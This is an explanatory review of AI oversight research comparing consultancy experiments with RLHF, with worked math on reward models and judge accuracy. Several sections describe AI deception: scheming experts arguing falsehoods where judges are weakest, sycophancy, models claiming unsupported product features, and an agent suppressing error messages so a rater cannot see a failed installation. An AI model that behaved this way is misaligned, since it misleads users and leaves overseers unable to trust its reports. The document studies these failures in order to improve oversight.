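# How preference raters differ from consultancy judges: the limits of a comparison in AI oversight

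## Consultancy, RLHF and why researchers compared them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good output from bad, which gets harder as models take on work that their overseers could not do themselves. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

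Consultancy is an experiment from AI oversight research in which one expert argues to a less informed judge for an answer that the experimenters picked at random, and that is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers before the same judge. They wrote that it matters whether debate beats consultancy because consultancy is a worst-case variant of RLHF. Other groups adopted both the baseline and this description, so readers can easily mistake a finding about how often a single expert fools a judge for a finding about RLHF. How far such a finding applies to RLHF depends on how similar the two procedures are.

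### RLHF, step by step

Most accounts of RLHF for language models follow the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This gave them a starting model that could already roughly follow instructions, which they then trained further using human feedback.

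First, people compare outputs. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example of a single pair. Someone asks two models whether they know who the South African president is. One replies "Jacob Zuma". The other replies that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second. The label records this preference but not the reason for it, which might have been accuracy, completeness or the cautious tone.

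Second, the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

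If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of winning. If one leads by one point, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ) over the dataset.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons cannot determine the absolute level. Developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably prefer the response to one with a lower score, not that the response is correct.

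Third, the developers train the policy, which is the name for the model they are trying to improve. It receives a prompt and writes one response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends there. A reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one called proximal policy optimization) then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score also carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who had used the same method earlier in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward as:

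R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_start(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. If training has made a response ten times as likely, its penalty is 2.3β. Averaged over responses, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, since its scores for unfamiliar text may be wrong.

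No people take part in the third step, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the newest policy's outputs and training a new reward model, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons were of outputs from models trained only to imitate demonstrations. So the raters mostly judged text from models that had not yet been optimized to please them, whereas a consultant tries to persuade the judge from the start.

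RLHF is also now only one part of the training a model receives after its initial training on text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning (the imitation stage above) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used where answers can be checked for correctness. On this account, RLHF mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

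### Assigned consultancy, step by step

Michael and colleagues needed a judge who knew less than the expert, so they asked questions about a story that only the expert could read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of long passages, from which they used only the science-fiction stories, averaging about 27,700 characters. They kept questions that most annotators had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every annotator had got right with unlimited time. Each question came with two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Since the stories are fiction, general knowledge hardly helps, and in 91% of the debates on this material, judges initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

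The experimenters then assign the consultant one of the two answers, with a 50% chance of each, and the consultant has to argue for it. In each round the consultant may write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 of quotations from the story. The interface marks genuine quotations, so the judge knows those words are in the story, but the judge has only the consultant's word for everything else. The judge writes back, and may ask questions, demand evidence or explain what remains unconvincing. The judge also gives a probability for each answer and decides whether to stop or continue.

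A judge's score for the session is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who ends at 90% on the right answer loses 0.15 points, someone who stays at 50% loses a full point, and someone at 90% on the wrong answer loses 3.3. Under this rule judges do best on average by reporting what they actually believe. The charge of 0.05 a round discourages them from dragging out the session until they have in effect read the story. The judges were paid by the hour whatever they scored, but the experimenters ranked them on a leaderboard and asked them to maximize their average.

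The judge only has to say which answer is true, and the experimenters know the correct answer. In some sessions the consultants were people, many of them from the New York University debate team, and in others the consultant was GPT-4. None of them learned from the judge's verdicts the way a policy learns from a reward.

### The argument for calling it a worst case

Michael and colleagues start from the concern that, if raters could not tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF would reward whatever sounds true and produce models that sound truthful whether or not they are. They count sycophancy, a model's tendency to echo the opinions it infers the user holds, as an early, documented case. Consultancy recreates the conditions for this problem by having a non-expert judge hear from only one expert, with no grounds for trusting it. The experimenters tell the consultant to defend a falsehood,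 rather than waiting for training to teach a model to mislead, and see whether the judge notices.

They conceded two differences in the same passage. Consultancy is explicitly adversarial whenever the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, while in RLHF dishonesty would have to arise implicitly, as a by-product of training. They also made the consultant argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time, whereas a model trained with RLHF may well be right more often than that. Both differences make RLHF look safer than consultancy, as one would expect if consultancy is the worst case.

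Other parts of the protocol help the judge, which makes the "worst case" label harder to defend. A consultancy judge can cross-examine the expert. Michael and colleagues included this partly because it makes consultancy a stronger and more realistic baseline, and elsewhere in the paper they describe RLHF as a single turn presented to a reward model that does not interact. A consultancy judge also has a personal stake in accuracy and can take as many rounds as seem worth the small penalty. "Worst case" is therefore a fair description of the expert's honesty but a doubtful one of the judge's position, which is in some ways better than a rater's and much better than a reward model's.

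Later papers repeated the comparison with small but important changes in wording. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with language models and expanded the material from one reading task to nine tasks, including mathematics and questions about images. They describe consultancy as simulating a worst-case variant of RLHF in which human feedback cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers. This description makes the worst case about the judge instead of the expert. It also assumes more than the experiment does, because consultancy measures how well a judge can distinguish correct from incorrect answers.

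In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also use the phrase "worst case variant" and call consultancy a simplified version of RLHF's oversight process. They dropped the judge's questions, which makes the protocol more like RLHF. But they also made it less similar by training their AI judge to treat the consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong, because an off-the-shelf model agreed with the consultant too readily.

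By then, some researchers had begun to drop the "worst case" qualifier. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called consultancy "the stand in for RLHF". In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a consultant argue about little-known scientific and technological developments and described this as simulating an RLHF supervision signal, without mentioning a worst case.

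### Why the side is random

The random assignment seems the oddest part of the analogy, since nobody trains a chatbot by telling it which answer to give. Michael and colleagues used it to give consultancy the same baseline as debate. In a debate, one side always argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so a judge who learns nothing from the arguments scores 50%.

The arithmetic is simple. Let a be the acceptance rate for correct answers, meaning how often the judge ends up agreeing when the consultant is right, and let b be the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. If the consultant is right a share q of the time, then

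judge's accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − b)

A judge who always believes the consultant has a = b = 1 and scores q. When q is one half, always believing the consultant and always disbelieving it both score 50%. To score higher, a judge must be able to distinguish when the consultant is right from when it is wrong.

If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge who accepted 95% of its correct answers and caught 40% of its errors would score 89.5%, slightly below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer unread. Under random assignment, the same judge would score 67.5%, well above the 50% for blind trust, so the judge's skill would show in the score.

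Random assignment also gives an experiment equal statistical power to study cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias*. Without it, a model with 90% accuracy would make only about ten errors in a hundred sessions. Some experimenters have since replaced random assignment with an exact balance. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, and Kenton and colleagues did the same.

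Assigning the consultant's side at random withholds information that real evaluators usually have. They tend to know which answer the model gives and that such models are mostly right. Recchia and colleagues worry that this knowledge alone may bias people towards agreement strongly enough to spoil an oversight method, and they point out that experiments with randomly assigned sides cannot show whether it does. The 50/50 split suits comparisons of debate and consultancy, which test how much a judge learns from the arguments, but it is less suited to forecasts about RLHF, which also need to measure the temptation to defer.

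Kenton and colleagues themselves thought that the consultant's 50/50 chance of being assigned a false answer probably made consultancy a weak baseline. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) had already proposed letting the expert choose its own answer, and some newer work has taken a similar approach. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses no consultant and instead compares debate with an actual training run on an AI judge's rewards.

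### The two procedures side by side

The consultancy column follows the original human-judge protocol, and the RLHF column follows InstructGPT.

| | Assigned consultancy (Michael and colleagues) | RLHF (Ouyang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the answer? | The experimenters, at random | The model itself |
| What are the questions? | Hard questions about a hidden story, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one | Whatever customers typed or contractors made up, from requests for stories to factual questions |
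| What does the judge have to say? | How probable it is that each answer is correct | Which of several responses is better |
| Can the judge question the expert? | Yes, at a small cost per round | No; the rater sees finished responses |
| Whose verdict does training use? | Nobody's; the judge's verdict only scores the session | The reward model's, in place of the raters' |

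## What changes in theory when the advocate chooses its answer

Unlike a consultant who is assigned an answer, a model in RLHF chooses its own, and training pushes it towards answers that score well. Roger's *Open consultancy* analyses what happens when an expert that may want to deceive its judge has the same freedom. Roger argues that this freedom helps when the judge finds the truth easier to believe than a lie, but otherwise leaves the judge less accurate than a coin flip.

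### Why a deceiver would argue for the truth

Roger treats consultancy as a training method. In the assigned form, a coin flip picks the side the expert must argue, and the expert's reward is the probability the judge gives to that side. After training, people repeat the same steps to answer new questions and follow the judge's verdict.

In open consultancy, the expert picks which side to argue and earns its reward as before. After training, people adopt the side the expert picks, without a judge. A chatbot's users are in much the same position, since they read responses that no rater has checked.

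For a given question, let c_true be the judge's probability after hearing the expert's best case for the correct answer, and c_false the judge's probability after hearing its best case for the wrong one. An expert that knows both numbers and wants only reward will

- argue for the correct answer if c_true > c_false
- argue for the wrong answer if c_true < c_false.

Under this rule, the expert's own wishes matter only when the two numbers are equal. Roger is considering a scheming model, one with hidden aims that might prefer to mislead people. Such a model can argue for falsehoods early in training, but wherever the truth is easier to argue for, each falsehood earns less reward than the truth would have, so training makes it rarer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a mild test of this. A model instructed to give wrong answers returned to right ones when it trained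 alone on an AI judge's verdicts, and only later began to exploit the judge. The test is mild because an instruction is easier to train away than an aim the model has acquired for itself.

Assigned consultancy also requires more of the judge than open consultancy does. The judge in assigned consultancy hears one case and has no other to compare it with, so accuracy above chance requires both that c_true exceeds c_false and that the judge knows roughly how convincing a correct answer should sound. In open consultancy, the expert makes the comparison, so the judge's scores only need to be in the right order.

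This creates a problem for anyone who also wants to train the judge. A judge who learned that the expert nearly always picks the truth would believe everything it said, and an expert that always gets the top score can't learn from its scores. Roger therefore recommends that judges score each justification as if a coin flip had decided which side the expert argued, and that they learn to do this from assigned consultancy, on questions whose answers the developers know.

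Roger lists some ways the scheme can fail even when the truth is easier to argue for. Training reinforces only what the expert tries, so an expert that deliberately never argues well for the truth may never earn a reward for it. A few harmful answers could also do irreparable damage before training stops the expert from giving them. Both problems also apply to debate.

### Noisy judges

*Open consultancy* also claims that free choice can beat debate. The main toy model gives the judge a slight and very noisy preference for the truth:

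c_true ~ N(ε, σ²), c_false ~ N(−ε, σ²), with ε much smaller than σ

Here convincingness is a score that can take any value and varies between hearings. If ε = 0.1σ, a debate judge who sides with the higher-scoring case is right about 56% of the time, and a consultancy judge who hears one case and accepts it when it scores above zero is right about 54% of the time. The open consultant is right every time, because it does best by backing the side with the higher average score, and noise in a single hearing doesn't change which side that is.

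The expert has to learn which average is higher, and training can teach it this by pooling many unreliable verdicts into a reliable preference. With these numbers, about 200 judgments of each side are enough to make the gap between the averages twice its standard error.

Roger concedes that the assumptions are somewhat unrealistic. The noise on the two sides must be independent, hearing both sides together must not change how convincing either is, and the expert must be unable to predict the noise. The last assumption matters most for RLHF, because if a policy can predict that a judge will err on a certain kind of question, the error is no longer noise and the policy can exploit it.

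In another toy model, the expert supports its answer with quotations, but few of them are in Spanish, the only language the judge can read. The expert does not know about the judge's limitation. A debate judge does little better than guess, but the open consultant always argues for the truth, in case the text is one where the judge can follow the evidence. So an expert can stay honest because it does not know its judge's weaknesses.

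Free choice also lets an expert think before committing to an answer. Suppose a mathematical claim can be settled only by a long calculation whose result is hard to predict. An expert assigned a side risks refuting its own position if it calculates honestly, whereas an open consultant does best to finish the calculation and then argue for the result.

### How close open consultancy is to RLHF

In an appendix, Roger says open consultancy is almost the same as the RLHF used to teach models to follow instructions. In RLHF, the policy produces an output meant to score highly with a reward model, and when a question calls for a justification, scoring highly is close to being convincing.

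Roger notes two differences between RLHF and open consultancy. First, reward models usually respond to things besides convincingness. This could make RLHF safer or less safe, since those things could include citing sources or flattery. Second, a reward model's original or later training may have included the true answers, which it can use to score a response. This makes RLHF safer on questions whose answers people already know, but doesn't help on questions people cannot answer.

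Later researchers have studied open consultancy in its own right. Recchia and colleagues, for instance, tested human judges in this setting with or without an added safeguard.

### Where the falsehood is easier to argue for

If c_false is greater than c_true, the argument reverses, and a fully trained open consultant gives the wrong answer every time, while a coin flip would be right half the time. If the two are equal, a scheming expert can lie without penalty. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was of this kind should have flipped a coin instead of consulting an AI. That is true, but it assumes people can recognize such questions.

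An invented example shows what happens when they cannot. Suppose that on 90 of 100 questions the judge accepts the correct answer 90% of the time and the false one 35% of the time. On the other 10, the judge accepts the correct answer 70% of the time and the false one 85%.

Under random assignment, the judge accepts 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88% of correct answers and 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 85% = 40% of falsehoods. It rejects the other 60% of falsehoods, so its accuracy is the average of 88% and 60%, which is 74%. Michael and colleagues likewise found that judges working with human consultants were 74% accurate and believed dishonest consultants 40% of the time. The split into 90 easy and 10 treacherous questions is made up, and many other splits would give the same totals.

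If a policy can choose its answer freely and is fully trained on the judge's verdicts, it gives the correct answer on the 90 questions and an incorrect one on the 10.

| Per 100 questions | Assigned side | Free choice, fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods argued for | 50 | 10 |
| Share of those falsehoods the judge accepts | 40% | 85% |
| Falsehoods accepted | 20 | 8.5 |
| Falsehoods accepted on the 10 treacherous questions | 4.25 | 8.5 |
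| Judge's accuracy | 74% | 82.5% |

When the advocate chooses its answer, it argues for falsehoods less often, but those falsehoods are concentrated on the questions where the judge is weakest. Someone who used the 40% figure to forecast RLHF would overestimate how many falsehoods the judge accepts, because that number falls by more than half. They would also underestimate how hard the remaining falsehoods are to catch, and miss that the number accepted on the treacherous questions has doubled. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models they had not trained to persuade. Judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when it had been assigned one.

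### How far training gets

The example assumes that training reaches its limit, but the incentive to go that far is weak. A policy that told the truth on all 100 questions would win acceptance 88% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the fully trained policy. To gain the extra 1.5 percentage points, a policy has to distinguish the treacherous questions from the ordinary ones. If it had to use one rule for all of them, it would do best by always telling the truth, because lies succeed only 40% of the time overall.

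The penalty for drifting away from the starting model also holds the policy back. With such a penalty, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the ideal result of training is

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where β is again the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the odds of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and does not simply select the highest-scoring response.

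Suppose the reward is the acceptance rate, β is 0.1, and the starting model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on every question. On the treacherous questions, training multiplies the odds of wrong answers by exp(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, which raises their rate from 10% to 33%. On the ordinary questions, wrong answers almost disappear. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 97%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a clear improvement and miss the increase in wrong answers on the treacherous questions.

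Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behavior more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the starting model's responses. They apply this to sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. When optimization is weak, sycophancy grows if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores, so sycophancy can grow even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing responses score exceptionally high. Sycophancy does not grow if the starting model never gives the false answer.

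Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar condition by following training step by step, using an algorithm that samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their model, wrong answers die out if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and take over if it accepts them less often. The gap between the two acceptance rates also affects how fast this happens. In the example, the gap is 55 points on the ordinary questions and −15 on the treacherous ones, so from an even mix, correct answers would spread on the ordinary questions about three times as fast as wrong answers would on the treacherous ones. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

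This analysis takes each prompt separately, but in real training, an update on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small models to say whether programs were correct or buggy. When the reward for proving a program buggy was high enough, the models also called more of the correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. In the worked example, training on the 90 questions could make the model more honest on the other 10, or training on the 10 could make it lie more on the 90.

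Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied flaws that nobody had planted, training small models on programming exercises with only about three tests each. A much larger set of tests then identified wrong programs that had earned a reward. These were concentrated on the exercises that an audit before training had marked as weakly tested, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The concentration barely showed in average performance, where models trained on the weak tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind models trained on the larger set.

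But the share of rewarded errors did not grow over 400 training steps, and the starting models already made the same mistakes. Some concentration can therefore occur without any strategy, because errors are rewarded wherever the checker is weak. The fully trained policy in the example would have learned to make more of these errors.

### Stating a belief and stating what pays

Saying that a model chooses its answer can mean that it states what it believes or that it states what training has rewarded. Roger's argument concerns only the second sense. These answers are the same on the 90 ordinary questions and differ on the other 10, so a truthful answer to an ordinary question does not show which sense applies. A consultant that has merely been asked to pick an answer, with no training on the judge's verdicts, mostly states what it believes. Its choices in an experiment may therefore be weak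 evidence about a policy that has been rewarded for convincing people.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found that RLHF can make models more likely to make claims their information doesn't support. Their models played a shopping assistant with private information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When the product lacked the feature, one model claimed the product had it 12% of the time before RLHF and 68% afterwards. When the information was missing, the model made that claim 21% of the time before RLHF and 85% afterwards.

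The researchers estimated what the model believed by asking it the same thing as a multiple-choice question and measuring the probability it gave each option. The model's claims had become less closely tied to these estimates, and the researchers concluded that it had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it. But their measure of belief is also one of the model's outputs, and RLHF may have changed that too.

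Bottman and Oblomkov looked inside the model instead. They gave it logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for saying "derivable" without proof, and could receive a different reward for saying "underivable" with a certificate that a checker accepted. When the honest answer earned a clearly lower reward on average, the model came to say "derivable" almost every time.

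Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. In ten models that had stopped answering honestly, the same probe still scored a derivable puzzle higher than an underivable one in 92% to 99% of pairs. The distinction was therefore still present in the models' activations, though their answers no longer reflected it. But training had also shifted the scores. With its original cutoff, the probe now classed 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, so we can't conclude that training left the models' beliefs unchanged.

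### Khan's objection and Michael's reply

Khan and Michael, who had each led experiments with consultancy as a baseline, responded in the comments on *Open consultancy*. Khan disputed the premise that the truth is easier to argue for. An expert can argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one of these arguments may accept either. A debate judge has to weigh them against each other and assign the two sides probabilities that add up to one, whereas in consultancy c_true and c_false come from separate hearings, so both can be close to one. Khan added that if the false answer is more convincing, a scheming consultant with a free choice will mislead at every opportunity, so assigned consultancy is clearly better in that case.

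Khan's argument shows that nothing in a single-expert protocol guarantees Roger's condition, but not how often the condition fails. When a judge finds both sides equally convincing, training doesn't push the model toward either one, so a model that started out truthful would tend to stay truthful and a schemer would be free to lie. The objection weakens Roger's claim of robustness against schemers more than it weakens a forecast about ordinary models that start out mostly right.

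Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, but said that when this starts to matter, and on which tasks, is an empirical question. Roger also conceded that the post may have overstated the case against assigned consultancy, but still thought people should be able to identify the questions on which a judge's verdict is uninformative. Standard RLHF has no step for identifying those questions.

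Michael had a different complaint, which was that the coin flip was meant to make protocols comparable, not to get answers in practice. Models can also choose their answers freely in debate. In a working system, the reward for winning debates would also train the policy that picks the answer, so the model would pick the answer most likely to win and defend it against the runner-up. On this view, open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted the point and suggested that assigned consultancy is useful as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work.

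Michael's reply shows that results from assigned consultancy were never forecasts of how often an RLHF model would mislead people, but it doesn't show that such a model would be safe. Michael expected new problems once models choose their own answers, such as judges who stop paying attention because the model is usually right. One remedy would be to focus supervision on cases where the model errs, and Michael noted that this would move the mix of right and wrong answers back towards 50/50.

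### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A lie can be easier to believe because the rater never saw the evidence against it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF under this condition. In one example, an AI agent has to install some software, and the rater judges its work from a log. The rater marks the agent down for a visible error, but the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If it hides a failed installation this way, the log shows no error, and the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

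Let p_hide be the probability that a rater who sees a silent log gives to a hidden failure. Count costs relative to not attempting the installation, and assume that a successful one looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Hiding then scores better than honest logging if

p_hide × (cost of a hidden failure) < cost of a visible failure

If the rater considers a hidden failure twice as bad as a visible one, the policy does better by hiding failures as long as p_hide is below one half. In simulations, the policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

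To generalize, they compare G, the true value of everything the policy did, with G_obs, the value that a rater would infer from what was visible. The rater's overestimate is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimate is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). They then define two faults by comparison with a truly optimal policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average E⁺ is higher and its average G_obs is higher too. It looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
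- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average E⁻ is lower but its average G is also lower. It sacrifices real value to make sure that the rater notices its work, for instance by filling the log with details nobody wants.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and RLHF would not select the truly optimal policy, then the selected policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that raters prefer whatever they believe to be better, with a standard allowance for random error. The proof therefore concerns missing information, not careless or biased raters.

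The definition of deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. Emmons, one of the researchers, tells Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that they wanted to define it without making claims about the agent's internal reasoning. An agent can meet the definition without understanding what the rater believes, as long as it learns by trial and error to behave in ways that leave the rater with a falsely favorable impression.

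RLHF can be riskier than consultancy when an agent can alter its own log, because the agent then has some control over the evidence. The consultancy judge also sees only part of the evidence, but the consultant cannot change the story.

### Measuring how much more truth pays

If free choice is safe only where the truth pays better, researchers should measure that difference directly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose to do so with the agent score difference:

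agent score difference = log c_true − log c_false

As before, c_true and c_false come from separate hearings, one where the expert argues for the correct answer and one where it argues for the wrong one. If the judge believes the expert with probability 0.8 in the first hearing and 0.6 in the second, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. A positive difference means the expert earns a higher reward by arguing for the correct answer.

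They argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure once experts choose their own answers. Today's models are mostly truthful, so a judge who believed everything would score well on accuracy. The agent score difference for such a judge would be zero, because an expert would score the same for lying as for telling the truth. Calculating this difference also doesn't require guessing how often experts will lie, so it applies equally to assigned and open consultancy.

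In a small trial with 100 grade-school mathematics problems, they compared several protocols, including Propaganda, which they present as a simplified model of RLHF. In Propaganda, the judge reads a single argument for one answer and cannot ask questions. They reported the results in a variant of the measure that, by their formula, equals twice the gap between c_true and c_false. Propaganda scored 1.23, and four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. This means c_true exceeded c_false by about 61 percentage points in Propaganda and by 14 to 18 in consultancy.

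They attribute the difference to the conversation, which seems to have given consultants more chances to manipulate the judge, a small language model. If so, being able to ask questions can be a handicap for a judge, even though it looks like an advantage over a rater. But they also gave the consultants different instructions from the Propaganda experts, so the conversation may not be the only cause. A judge who heard no argument scored 1.24, which suggests that this judge could solve many of the problems unaided. On harder questions, the RLHF-like setting might do much worse.

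An average can also hide the questions that matter most. With acceptance rates in place of probabilities, the agent score difference in the worked example is 0.94 on the 90 ordinary questions and −0.19 on the 10 treacherous ones, for an average of 0.83. A policy that could recognize the 10 treacherous questions would learn to lie on all of them, even though the average suggests a strong incentive to tell the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases as well as the average.

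## Experiments that compare assigned and chosen answers without training

In most consultancy experiments, nobody trains the expert. A person or an off-the-shelf model argues for an answer, and the researchers record how often the judge accepts it. This can show how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, and whether they do worse when the expert argues for an answer it chose instead of an assigned one.

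### Good liars and bad ones

The first results came from experiments by Michael and colleagues, in which human experts argued for assigned answers. Adding a second expert to argue the other side raised judges' accuracy from 74% to 84%. The researchers attributed 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, and more skilled consultants would presumably be better at obscuring it.

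GPT-4 was much worse than the human consultants at arguing for falsehoods, so the rate at which judges accept falsehoods, which was 40% with human consultants, depends on the consultant's skill at lying as well as the judge's skill at detecting lies. A lower rate with an AI consultant may only mean that the model was bad at lying, or that its developers had trained it not to lie.

Khan and colleagues varied the expert's skill by having a model draft several arguments and submit the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most convincing. This selection can help an expert argue for either the correct or the incorrect answer. When experts are assigned each equally often, accuracy depends only on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers. If better persuasion raises both rates by ten percentage points, accuracy stays the same, although the judge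 now accepts ten more of every hundred incorrect answers. Judges became more accurate as the experts became more persuasive in debate, but not in consultancy.

### When the consultant argues for its own answer

Kenton and colleagues compared assigned and chosen answers on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The consultant was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, though only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images. Each question had two options, the correct answer and a wrong one picked at random.

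| Type of task | What the questions tested | What the judge lacked | How often the consultant chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (three tasks) | Understanding of an article | The article | 88% |
| Closed (five tasks) | Mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions | Only ability, if the judge was a weaker model | 84% |
| Multimodal (one task) | College-level questions with images | Nothing | 71% |

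The researchers ran every question twice, once with the consultant assigned to each side. They then asked the consultant's model the same question directly and kept the session in which the assigned side matched the model's answer. They called these sessions open consultancy, even though the consultant had been assigned its side rather than choosing it during the session.

Roger noticed that, in the published results, a weak judge would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. The researchers checked their code and found that they had picked the sessions using the judge's own answer to the question instead of the consultant's. Correcting this raised the weak judges' accuracy to roughly what the consultant's model achieved when it answered alone.

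In the corrected results, judges were accurate when the consultant had chosen correctly and inaccurate when it had not. The researchers also describe the judge as equally convinced in both cases, which is the same finding. A judge that agrees with the consultant 90% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right, scores 90% on the questions the consultant gets right and 10% on those it gets wrong. If the consultant is right 84% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy is 77%, lower than the 84% it would get by always agreeing.

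Kenton and colleagues conclude that training on a weak judge's verdicts could amplify the mistakes a consultant already makes. Judges caught more of these mistakes when a second model argued against the chosen answer, but also rejected more correct answers.

Roger was not surprised by the result, and saw open consultancy as a way to draw out what a model believes, but not to catch the model's own mistakes. Roger wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be convincing would still argue for what it believed. The researchers replied that they were interested in the feedback a consultant would receive in training, and so in the judge's answer as well as the consultant's.

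Even for that purpose, their comparison is incomplete, because it compares correct choices on some questions with wrong choices on others, whereas training depends on how the judge treats the two sides of the same question. A judge might accept 90% of the consultant's mistakes but reward the correct answers to those questions slightly more. Training would then correct the mistakes instead of amplifying them.

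### Why chosen errors were harder to catch

Judges did about equally well on correct answers whether the consultant had chosen them or been assigned them, but they did worse on wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because consultants tend to choose wrong answers on hard questions, while random assignment produces wrong answers equally often on easy and hard ones.

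This is plausible, but their comparison allows another explanation. They picked the chosen errors from the assigned sessions, so every chosen error is also an assigned one. On the closed tasks, the consultant's own answer was wrong 16% of the time, so it would have given about 16% of its assigned falsehoods anyway. The other 84% contradicted its own answer. The result therefore shows that judges believed falsehoods more often when they matched the consultant's own answer than when they contradicted it.

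This difference could come from the difficulty of the questions or from the consultant's sincerity. The researchers note that developers had used RLHF to make these models honest, among other things, which may have made them worse at arguing for a falsehood. A consultant defending its own mistake doesn't have this handicap. To separate the two explanations, one could look at the same hard questions with the consultant assigned to the correct side. If the judge was also less willing to accept the truth in those cases, the questions were probably hard to judge. If not, the sincerity of the argument may matter more.

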